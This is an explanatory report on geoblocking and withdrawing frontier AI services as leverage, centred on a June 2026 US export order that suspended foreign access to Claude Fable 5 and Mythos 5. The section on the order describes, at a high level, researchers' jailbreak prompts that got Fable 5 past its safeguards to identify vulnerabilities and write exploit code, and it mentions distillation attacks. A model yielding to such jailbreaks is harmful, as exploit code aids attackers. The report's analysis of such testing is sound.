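# Withdrawing or Geoblocking Frontier AI Services as Leverage over Governments

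## Who can cut a country off from an AI model, and how is it done?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies develop these models, nearly all of them in the United States or China. People elsewhere mostly use them over the internet, on computers that the developer or a business partner runs, so a country can lose access without anything happening inside its borders. "Cutoff" here means any ending or refusal of access to an AI service for a country or a class of users, whoever decides it.

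Three actors can cut a country off from an AI model. The developer can end an existing service (withdrawal), or delay or never start a new one (withholding). The home state, whose law governs the developer, can order the developer to stop serving foreigners. The host state, whose people use a model developed elsewhere, can bar that model from its territory.

Often one actor decides on a cutoff and another carries it out. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In 2023 Italy's data protection authority decided to cut off ChatGPT, and its developer, OpenAI, blocked access.

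Cutoffs also differ in purpose. A company may be obeying the law of its own country or of its users' country. A company or a government may want to prevent harm, for instance by keeping a model that is good at finding software flaws away from hostile intelligence services. Or the aim may be leverage, the power to change a government's decision by threatening or imposing a cutoff. Unlike a cutoff for legal or safety reasons, which achieves its purpose once access ends, a cutoff for leverage succeeds only if the government gives way, and access then normally comes back.

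In practice, these purposes overlap. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks" together as grounds for excluding certain regions. Public explanations are also weak evidence of motive, since a company that wants to pressure a government can nearly always point to some legal risk. An explicit offer to restore the service if the government changes a particular rule is a better sign of leverage.

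The main cases divide roughly as follows.

| Case | Who decided | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Home state | Preventing harm |
| Facebook's removal of news in Australia, February 2021 | Company | Leverage over a pending law |
| US controls on advanced chips for China, from October 2022 | Home state | Preventing harm (national security) |
| Meta's withholding of multimodal Llama models from the EU, 2024 | Developer | Avoiding legal risk, by Meta's account; possibly leverage as well |
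| Italy's block of ChatGPT, March and April 2023 | Host state | Enforcing privacy law |
| Anthropic's bar on Chinese-controlled companies, September 2025 | Developer | Preventing harm, with legal risk as a second ground |

### How a model reaches its users

A closed model runs only on servers that its developer or the developer's cloud partners control. People can reach it in three ways. They can open an account on the developer's app or website. They can use another company's software, which sends text to the model and receives its answers through an interface called an API. A bank's customer-service tool may work this way without customers knowing whose model it uses. Their employer can also buy access to the model from a cloud company such as Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models alongside storage and computing power.

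Whichever route a user takes, their words travel to a data centre, where the model computes a reply that is sent back. The model never reaches the user's device. A developer can therefore end access by refusing to answer requests, and can do so very quickly if it is willing to cut off everyone. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe access to such models as a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw within days, without notice and regardless of alliances.

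The difficulties with selective blocking all start because the developer knows less about its users when it reaches them through other companies. In its own app, the developer has an account for each person. Through the API, it has an account for a business, which may have millions of customers the developer never deals with. Through a cloud reseller, even that business may be primarily the reseller's customer.

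The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, as files that anyone with enough computing power can download and run. The developer can later delete the files from its own page, stop issuing updates or change the licence for the next version, but it cannot remove or change copies already on other people's machines. A developer or home state that wants to keep such a model from a country therefore has to act before publication.

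A government can still cut off some users of open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a single AI chip holds. Most people who use a model of that size will rent it from a company with the hardware, and a government can order that company to stop. Open weights therefore protect a country only to the extent that someone at home or in a friendly country has the machines to run them.

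### What the country lists show

Developers set out whom they serve in lists of supported countries. OpenAI publishes only the places where it offers its API, keeps no separate list of exclusions, and treats any place missing from the list as unsupported. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and the list that Google publishes for its Gemini API follow the same pattern. In the versions that the three companies had online between spring and summer 2026, the notable differences were these:

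| Place | OpenAI API | Claude | Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Yes | No | No |
| Ethiopia, Sudan, Yemen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ukraine | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |

US sanctions help explain the first row, at least for Cuba, Iran and North Korea, but not the rows below it. All three companies are subject to the same US law, yet Google offers its API in Venezuela while OpenAI and Anthropic do not. OpenAI also serves about a dozen countries that Anthropic leaves out, many of them at war or recently so. Much of where these services are available is therefore up to the companies, and none of the three lists gives a reason for any particular omission.

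A company that leaves a country out is not necessarily being hostile either. When Anthropic opened its Claude website to 95 countries in 2023, VentureBeat noted that Canada was not among them, and Google's chatbot was also unavailable there.

A country's access to a model can also depend on which of a company's services its users try. Google directs people outside its list of supported countries to the same models on its cloud platform. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* is slightly longer than the company's API list, mainly because it names overseas territories such as Greenland and Guadeloupe.

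Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, as in force in December 2026, anyone who uses the service from a country not on the lists, or offers access there, risks having their account blocked or suspended.

### The means of blocking

The simplest check uses the connection address. Every request comes with an internet address, because the developer needs somewhere to send the answer. Commercial databases match ranges of addresses to countries, and a developer geoblocks a country by refusing requests from its ranges. The address shows the location of the machine that connects, which is usually also the location of the user. Google tells users of Colab, its service for running code on rented computers, that region limits depend on the location of the Colab machine, not the user. The two locations can also differ when someone uses a virtual private network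 (VPN), which passes a user's traffic through a computer somewhere else.

Address checks also block legitimate users. OpenAI warns customers from supported countries that they may be unable to log in while travelling in an unsupported one, and that the error can persist after they return. Developers can refuse addresses that belong to known VPN services, but many people and companies use VPNs for ordinary security, so a stricter filter locks out more legitimate users. *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* (Jin, 2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT in October, reported that users in Russia and elsewhere were losing Claude accounts over VPN use, although Anthropic had announced no change of policy.

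Phone and payment checks provide further evidence of a user's location. Anthropic has required a phone number from a supported location at login, and OpenAI blocks users whose payment method comes from outside its list of supported locations. Phone numbers and bank cards are harder to change than an address, but they show only which country's operator issued the number and where the bank is, not where the user is now. An emigrant may keep a number from their old country for years. Payment checks also miss users of free services, who have no card on file.

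Apple and Google can remove an AI app from a single country's app store because they run a separate storefront for each country and assign customers to one by the country in which they registered their store account. Removal blocks new downloads and, eventually, updates. Copies already on people's phones remain, and so do the website and the API, so removal is a weak tool against businesses and programmers. It appeals mainly to host states, because a government with no leverage over a foreign AI developer may have considerable leverage over Apple's and Google's local business.

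Ownership screening restricts access based on who controls a customer, regardless of the customer's location. Anthropic's 2025 rule, for example, excludes companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions, because such firms had been using subsidiaries abroad to get access. This method can identify a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, which an address check cannot. However, it depends on corporate records that may be out of date or opaque, has trouble with control that does not rest on shareholding, and does not cover employees who sign up as private individuals.

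Companies can try to close that last gap with identity checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a procedure in which individuals show a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. When the checks began, Anthropic said they applied to a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. A document check establishes who someone is much better than a phone number does, but it does not always establish nationality, because a driving licence generally shows residence rather than citizenship and a passport does not reveal whether its holder has a second one.

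Developers can also restrict access through contracts with cloud resellers. Because the cloud company holds the customer relationship, the developer has to bind it by contract to apply the same regional limits, and then rely on its checks. Such a contract can cover customers the developer cannot see, but its effectiveness depends on the least careful seller in the chain. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that ran tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts across Anthropic's own API and third-party clouds, so closing one account or channel did not end the traffic.

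### Why nationality is harder to sort than location

On every route, each request gives the developer some indication of the user's location. The indication may be wrong, but the developer can act on it automatically. Requests don't indicate citizenship, so someone has to collect a document from each person to learn it. On the API and cloud routes, the developer can't do this because it has no dealings with the end users.

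Anthropic has a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, that gives Claude to 50,000 of the company's staff in 56 countries. A rule about location would require Anthropic to check where connections come from, while one about nationality would require Tata to establish the citizenship of 50,000 people, report it, keep it current, and make sure that no internal tool passes one employee's question through another's account.

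Automated software makes this worse. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected businesses, points out that companies have built model access into sales platforms, code-management systems and autonomous agents that send requests by themselves. Export controls, which require government permission before a technology goes to foreign places or persons, can apply to all of these. They can also apply inside the home state, because the law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on domestic soil as a "deemed export". If a foreign engineer in California and her American colleague share an office, a network address and a company account, the provider cannot tell them apart by their traffic.

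Anthropic therefore shut the two models off for everyone in June 2026, in Greenberg Traurig's words, "rather than attempting to segment access by nationality". A developer that had already checked every user's identity documents could have cut off only the users the order covered. But it would have had to put hundreds of millions of people through those checks to prepare for an order that might never come.

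### How much gets through

Measurements of leakage are patchy, and most concern users in China and Russia. The most careful is by Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*. They took scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart by vocabulary, such as the word "delve". They then ran the classifier on preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. By August 2023, it flagged about 22% of preprints from China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, as using ChatGPT, compared with 11% from countries where OpenAI did offer it.

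The study is strong evidence that the block did not bring use anywhere near zero, but weaker evidence that it had no effect. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no serious rival, the study found no significant difference between countries with and without access. A gap appeared only later, when other models could have produced some of the text. Scientists who write in a second language also have more reason to use a chatbot to polish their prose. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still slightly higher where OpenAI had blocked access. But comparing countries cannot show what Chinese scientists would have done with open access. The study also predates OpenAI's tightening of its API block in July 2024 and the spread of identity checks.

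*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models without regional limits. Among papers from two leading 2024 conferences, it found 92 projects that used model APIs, of which 21 (23%) used at least one shadow API. Some of these customers are attracted by lower prices, so the share doesn't reflect evasion of regional limits alone.

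They also tested 24 of the resold models, and nearly half failed a test of whether they were the models advertised. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Some users who seem to have got round a block are therefore using something worse, and simply counting them will make the block look less effective than it is.

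Server counts do not settle the matter either. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports over 10,800 relays that hide these users' identities, far fewer than the 80,000 in the title. Neither figure shows how many people use each server.

*Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (www1.ru, 2026) reports a mobile operator's data for early 2026. ChatGPT had a 7% share among users of AI services in Russia, compared with 67% for the Russian company Yandex's assistant and 29% for the Chinese model DeepSeek. ChatGPT's true share may well be higher, since an operator will tend to miss traffic that goes through a VPN. But the ranking suggests that many people faced with a block switch to an easily available substitute instead of getting around it.

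Users also get around blocks imposed by host states. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italians searched more for VPNs once ChatGPT was blocked. Russia's blocking of the messaging service Telegram is a larger test, though from outside AI. By early April 2026 Telegram was reachable without a VPN only 5% of the time, according to OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, which also put the share of Russians using VPNs at 40% or more. Telegram had over 94 million Russian users in the first quarter. In June it had 75.7 million a month, Meduza (2026) reported. If the two figures are comparable, Telegram lost only about a fifth of its audience under an almost complete block. People will go to more trouble for a messenger that all their friends use than for a chatbot with local rivals, so the share of users Telegram kept is probably near the upper end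 of what a blocked chatbot would keep.

Stricter checks on people seem to work better than checks on their connections. Claude was never officially available in Russia in the period these reports cover, yet it had paying users there. In mid-November 2026 Anthropic extended its rules to employees of Russian-registered companies even when they are abroad, closed some accounts and asked other users for documents. Charter'97's *Nearly 90% Of Russians Have No Access To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported an estimate that up to 90% of Claude's Russian users may have run into restrictions, and that fewer than 5% of those who submitted documents passed. The estimate is from MWS AI, a Russian AI company, and is based on market contacts, social media posts and a survey of subscribers, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. If they are even roughly right, the workarounds that get users past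 an address check are much less effective when they are asked for a passport.

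## What happened when Washington cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software as part of a programme called Project Glasswing. This kind of restricted release is called trusted access.

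Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred contractors from using its models on military work.

Anthropic and the administration had also clashed over which foreign organisations could use Mythos. Anthropic had given an earlier version to a small group of US companies in April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the dispute to the list of later recipients. Anthropic proposed 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved them. Anthropic then added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic reportedly cut off a telecommunications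 company soon after the government asked, but the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### The order of 12 June

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, that is, to get it to do something its safeguards are supposed to block. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

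Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

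On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. At 1 p.m. Washington time, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a source at Anthropic told Axios. The company did not do so. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone because it could not sort users by nationality.

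The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world and "until further notice", according to the Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick said he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. An expert quoted in the article said the Commerce Department had never before used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies.

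Four members of the House of Representatives from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for his legal and factual grounds for the order. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), describes the order as an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rulemaking. Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

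The ban on foreign access was probably, at least in part, a means of making Anthropic fix or withdraw its models. Officials had first asked Anthropic to take the models down altogether, and an is-informed letter was a quick way to compel the company to act. Export controls are an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal can type the same prompts as a foreign one, and the order, read literally, did not restrict most Americans' access.

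### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, gave the administration's account in a post on X the next day. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's account, and the two differ on nearly every important point.

| | Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak did | Got past the guardrails and made a cyber weapon operable | Turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find |
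| What officials asked for | A fix or a withdrawal | A withdrawal within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat |
| How Anthropic answered | It refused, and put its consumer product ahead of safety | It explained why the finding was minor |
| Why the order followed | The government had no other option left and acted reluctantly | The government misunderstood the finding |

On the technical question, the public evidence favours Anthropic. The company later gave the same task to other models, and all of them could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity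 executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no specifics and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

Sacks has a better case on how Anthropic behaved. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. Anthropic did produce a fix in under three weeks by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests.

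But nobody could have built that in 90 minutes. If Anthropic's side is right about the deadline, the company could only withdraw the model or defy the government that Friday afternoon. It had some reason to feel safe before then, because it had told officials about the launch several times beforehand and, according to a source close to the company, they had not objected.

Officials gave other reasons for the ban. One told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for that suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. These problems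 call for different remedies, since a new classifier that deals with one jailbreak does nothing to harden government computers. People outside the talks therefore could not easily tell what would end the ban, and the House members asked Lutnick for the criteria for lifting it.

Some critics suspected a political motive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, while Sacks denied any connection with that dispute. The administration said it singled out Anthropic because no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That is a reasonable ground for treating Mythos 5 differently, since Anthropic itself describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. It is a weaker ground for banning Fable 5, unless the jailbreak did unlock Mythos-level abilities.

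### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that they resumed later in the month with Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown in a leading role, while chief executive Dario Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction. It also reports that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

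On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 members, all US companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 stayed under the ban. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

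On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned more slowly abroad because Anthropic was still working out with the government which foreign partners could have it.

In return, Anthropic accepted three undertakings that Lutnick set out in his letter, as reported by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*:

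- to look for security risks in the models and address them proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to inform the government of any malicious activity.

Anthropic announced more specific commitments the same day:

- early access for government testers to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help;
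- quick notice to the government of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and advance copies of its reports on threats;
- dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power for joint research;
- work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

The government probably gained less from the order than the length of the two lists suggests. Anthropic described its commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and it had been letting the government test models before release for nearly two years. Amodei had also argued in an essay that same month for giving the government power to block a dangerous model, though with protection against arbitrary decisions.

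The larger change was in who decides whether a model should be withdrawn. On 12 June Anthropic had judged for itself that the jailbreak did not justify a withdrawal. Under the June settlement, Lutnick can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments, so breaking them can bring a penalty even though they are formally voluntary. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the continuing risk of the government shutting down its models could hinder the sale.

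The order therefore worked as leverage, but over an American company. The government offered to restore access in exchange for changes and got at least some of them.

### What allied governments lost

The cutoff affected allied governments that had no part in the decision. The EU secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The ban reportedly covered even Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, the United States' closest intelligence partners in the Five Eyes alliance. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* also lists the UK's AI Security Institute among those reportedly affected. The institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards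 before the launch.

The British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Insiders thought Trump was more likely to lift the ban for everyone than to exempt one ally.

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American admission that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He mainly appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy US AI if they feared Washington could shut it off at any moment. He also said France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. Ursula von der Leyen,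 president of the European Commission, made a similar argument more gently, saying that the American and European financial systems are connected and that both sides gain if Europe can use the best models.

Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" and that the order began an era of weaponising American AI against traditional allies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis to warn about relying on a single provider. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it.

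At the G7 summit, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme under which approved countries or companies outside the United States could use the most advanced American models. But the joint statement only asked officials and experts to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to Stargardter (2026), *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the meeting produced no firm outcome.

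There is little evidence that allied protests affected what Washington did next. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American, and Fable 5 returned wherever Anthropic had offered it before, in friendly and unfriendly countries alike. Macron's commercial argument may have carried some weight, but the administration already had its own reason to settle quickly. Rozenshtein had noted two days earlier that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry.

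Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that the order is significant because it did not distinguish between adversaries and allies. For the same reason, the order is a poor example of leverage over governments. Washington asked nothing of Britain or France in return for access, so there was nothing they could concede to get it back.

### OpenAI's US-only preview

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 received partial clearance, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models, at the administration's request, only to a small group of partners approved by the US government. It planned a wider release in the following weeks. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that the preview was limited to the United States.

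OpenAI apparently agreed without a licence requirement or a threat of penalties. The order against Anthropic may well be the reason. Two weeks earlier, a person familiar with that order had told Axios that it amounted to a licensing regime in practice and that companies "will not screw with the White House" from then on. But OpenAI might have agreed anyway. An executive order of 2 June had already invited developers to show their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. OpenAI was unhappy with the arrangement and called the government's reviews unsustainable.

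The request to OpenAI also makes it less likely that the June order was only a way of punishing Anthropic. Foreign users lost much less this time, because OpenAI withheld a new model without withdrawing an old one. No hospital or bank abroad lost a tool it was already using, and the EU still had GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier OpenAI model for security work. A delay of a few weeks also gives an allied government less to protest about than an overnight shutdown. If such delays became routine, though, foreign defenders would get new tools later than American defenders.

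### Is access becoming a tool of influence over allies?

By early July some observers thought that Washington had begun to use access for diplomatic ends. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* describes frontier models, chips and data centres as new instruments of American influence, and treats the restrictions as part of Trump's transactional approach to alliances. Trump had said in an interview that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe "has to be very careful".

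In late June, while the restrictions were still in place, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other inputs for AI. The timing is the most suggestive evidence that the cutoff gave Washington leverage, since governments that wanted access to Mythos had a reason to please Washington that week. But Axios does not report that anyone offered access in exchange for joining, and the Europeans had their own reasons to want secure supplies.

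European officials did seem to expect such an exchange at some point. The EU was preparing technology talks with the United States that were likely to cover frontier models, and a Commission spokesperson said beforehand that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The United Arab Emirates worried instead that the controls would simply be imposed on trusted partners. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, wanted those partners to help design them.

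These accounts are good evidence that the United States could use access as leverage over its allies, and that the allies knew it. But none of them identifies a policy that an ally had to change to get a model back, so they are weak evidence that the United States used this leverage in the summer of 2026.

Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 raised the possibility that developers would favour American institutions without being ordered to. The company released the model on 1 September without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute, according to a Financial Times report covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organisations did get access. British officials feared that US companies were aligning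 themselves with a protectionist White House. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute think tank called the episode "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of testing institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. That may be right, but one withheld model is weak evidence for it. Days earlier, OpenAI had let the same British institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and that week Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5.

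## What legal power do the United States and China have over foreign use of their models?

The US government based its June order on export law, which Congress and the Commerce Department wrote mainly for goods, software and technical data. That law gives the government fairly clear power over copies of a model, but its power over foreigners who only use a model on American servers is much less certain, and no court has ruled on it. China has proposed to control copies of models but not ordinary use.

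### The legal basis of the June order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department restrict exports to protect national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology". Technology here means information, such as the drawings for a jet engine, that someone needs to develop, produce or use another item.

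Sending an item out of the United States is an export. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Foreign persons are people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and companies incorporated outside the United States.

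BIS normally adds an item to a public control list, which exporters check to see whether they need a licence. With an is-informed letter, BIS can require a single company to get a licence without first listing the item. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein notes, but never to stop people using an AI model.

According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter to Anthropic cited two provisions. One is a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

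The regulation fits Lutnick's stated worry, but the order went further, covering a Canadian hospital as well as a Russian spy agency. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for the worry, but it calls a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, unprecedented. The ECRA section is broader than the regulation, but Commerce would still have to show that foreigners who use a model are receiving an export.

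### Weights, outputs and ordinary use

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things a control might cover: the model's weights (its trained parameters), the dangerous content it can produce, and any use of the running model.

The case for controlling weights is the strongest, because they are the model itself. But the weights stay on the server when someone in Paris uses Claude, so a control on them could not justify cutting off ordinary foreign users. It would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic who handle the weights, and Rozenshtein warns that these may include the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. It would also apply if Anthropic or a cloud partner wanted to run the model in a data centre abroad, since that means exporting a copy.

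Dangerous outputs are a more plausible ground for that. If a foreign user asks for working attack code and the model writes it, the reply may itself be controlled technology, and it clearly reaches the user. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter named the two models rather than any outputs, and did not specify which controlled items those outputs would help someone build.

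Most replies also have nothing to do with hacking. To ban all foreign use on this ground, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous replies and that only a complete ban could. That argument depends on the disputed facts of the Amazon jailbreak. It was probably weak for Fable 5, because much less capable models could write the same exploit code, and stronger for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

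The order covered any use of the running model, and here the government's legal position is weakest. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and all three opinions were still on its website in June. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, foreigners may use software on an American server as long as they cannot download it and do not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. Someone who types a question to Claude and reads the answer seems to meet these conditions, unless the answer itself is controlled. The Harvard essay also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that theoretical or potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it.

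Commerce could reply that heavy use does give away a model's technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this.

The essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations do not treat sharing object code with a foreigner as releasing the source. The comparison is helpful but inconclusive, because a company can automate distillation on a very large scale. Even so, the risk of distillation would much more easily justify limiting accounts that send millions of questions than banning every foreigner.

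Anthropic might also have relied on an exemption for published software, which the Harvard essay describes as a plausible option. But Anthropic hasn't published either model and only lets people use them. The exemption fits open-weight models much better. Once an American developer has put a model's weights online for anyone to download, US export law probably no longer controls them.

Some export lawyers side with the government. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that officials who fear a dangerous release can reasonably stop it first and settle the technical merits later. This is a good argument for acting quickly, but it assumes that using a model counts as an export, which is the main point in dispute.

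Sanctions law might have been an alternative, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the statute behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. The Harvard essay concludes that no existing body of law squarely supports the June order.

### Rules, bills and a lawsuit

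The United States had tried to control models once before, in January 2025, when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule days before President Biden left office. Alongside new limits on chips, the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It did not restrict foreigners' ordinary use of those models. The National Law Review explains that it did try to stop Chinese companies from developing AI on rented American computers, by presuming that some of these rentals would end in an unlawful export of the finished model. BIS therefore still justified restricting a remote service by the possible export of a model's weights.

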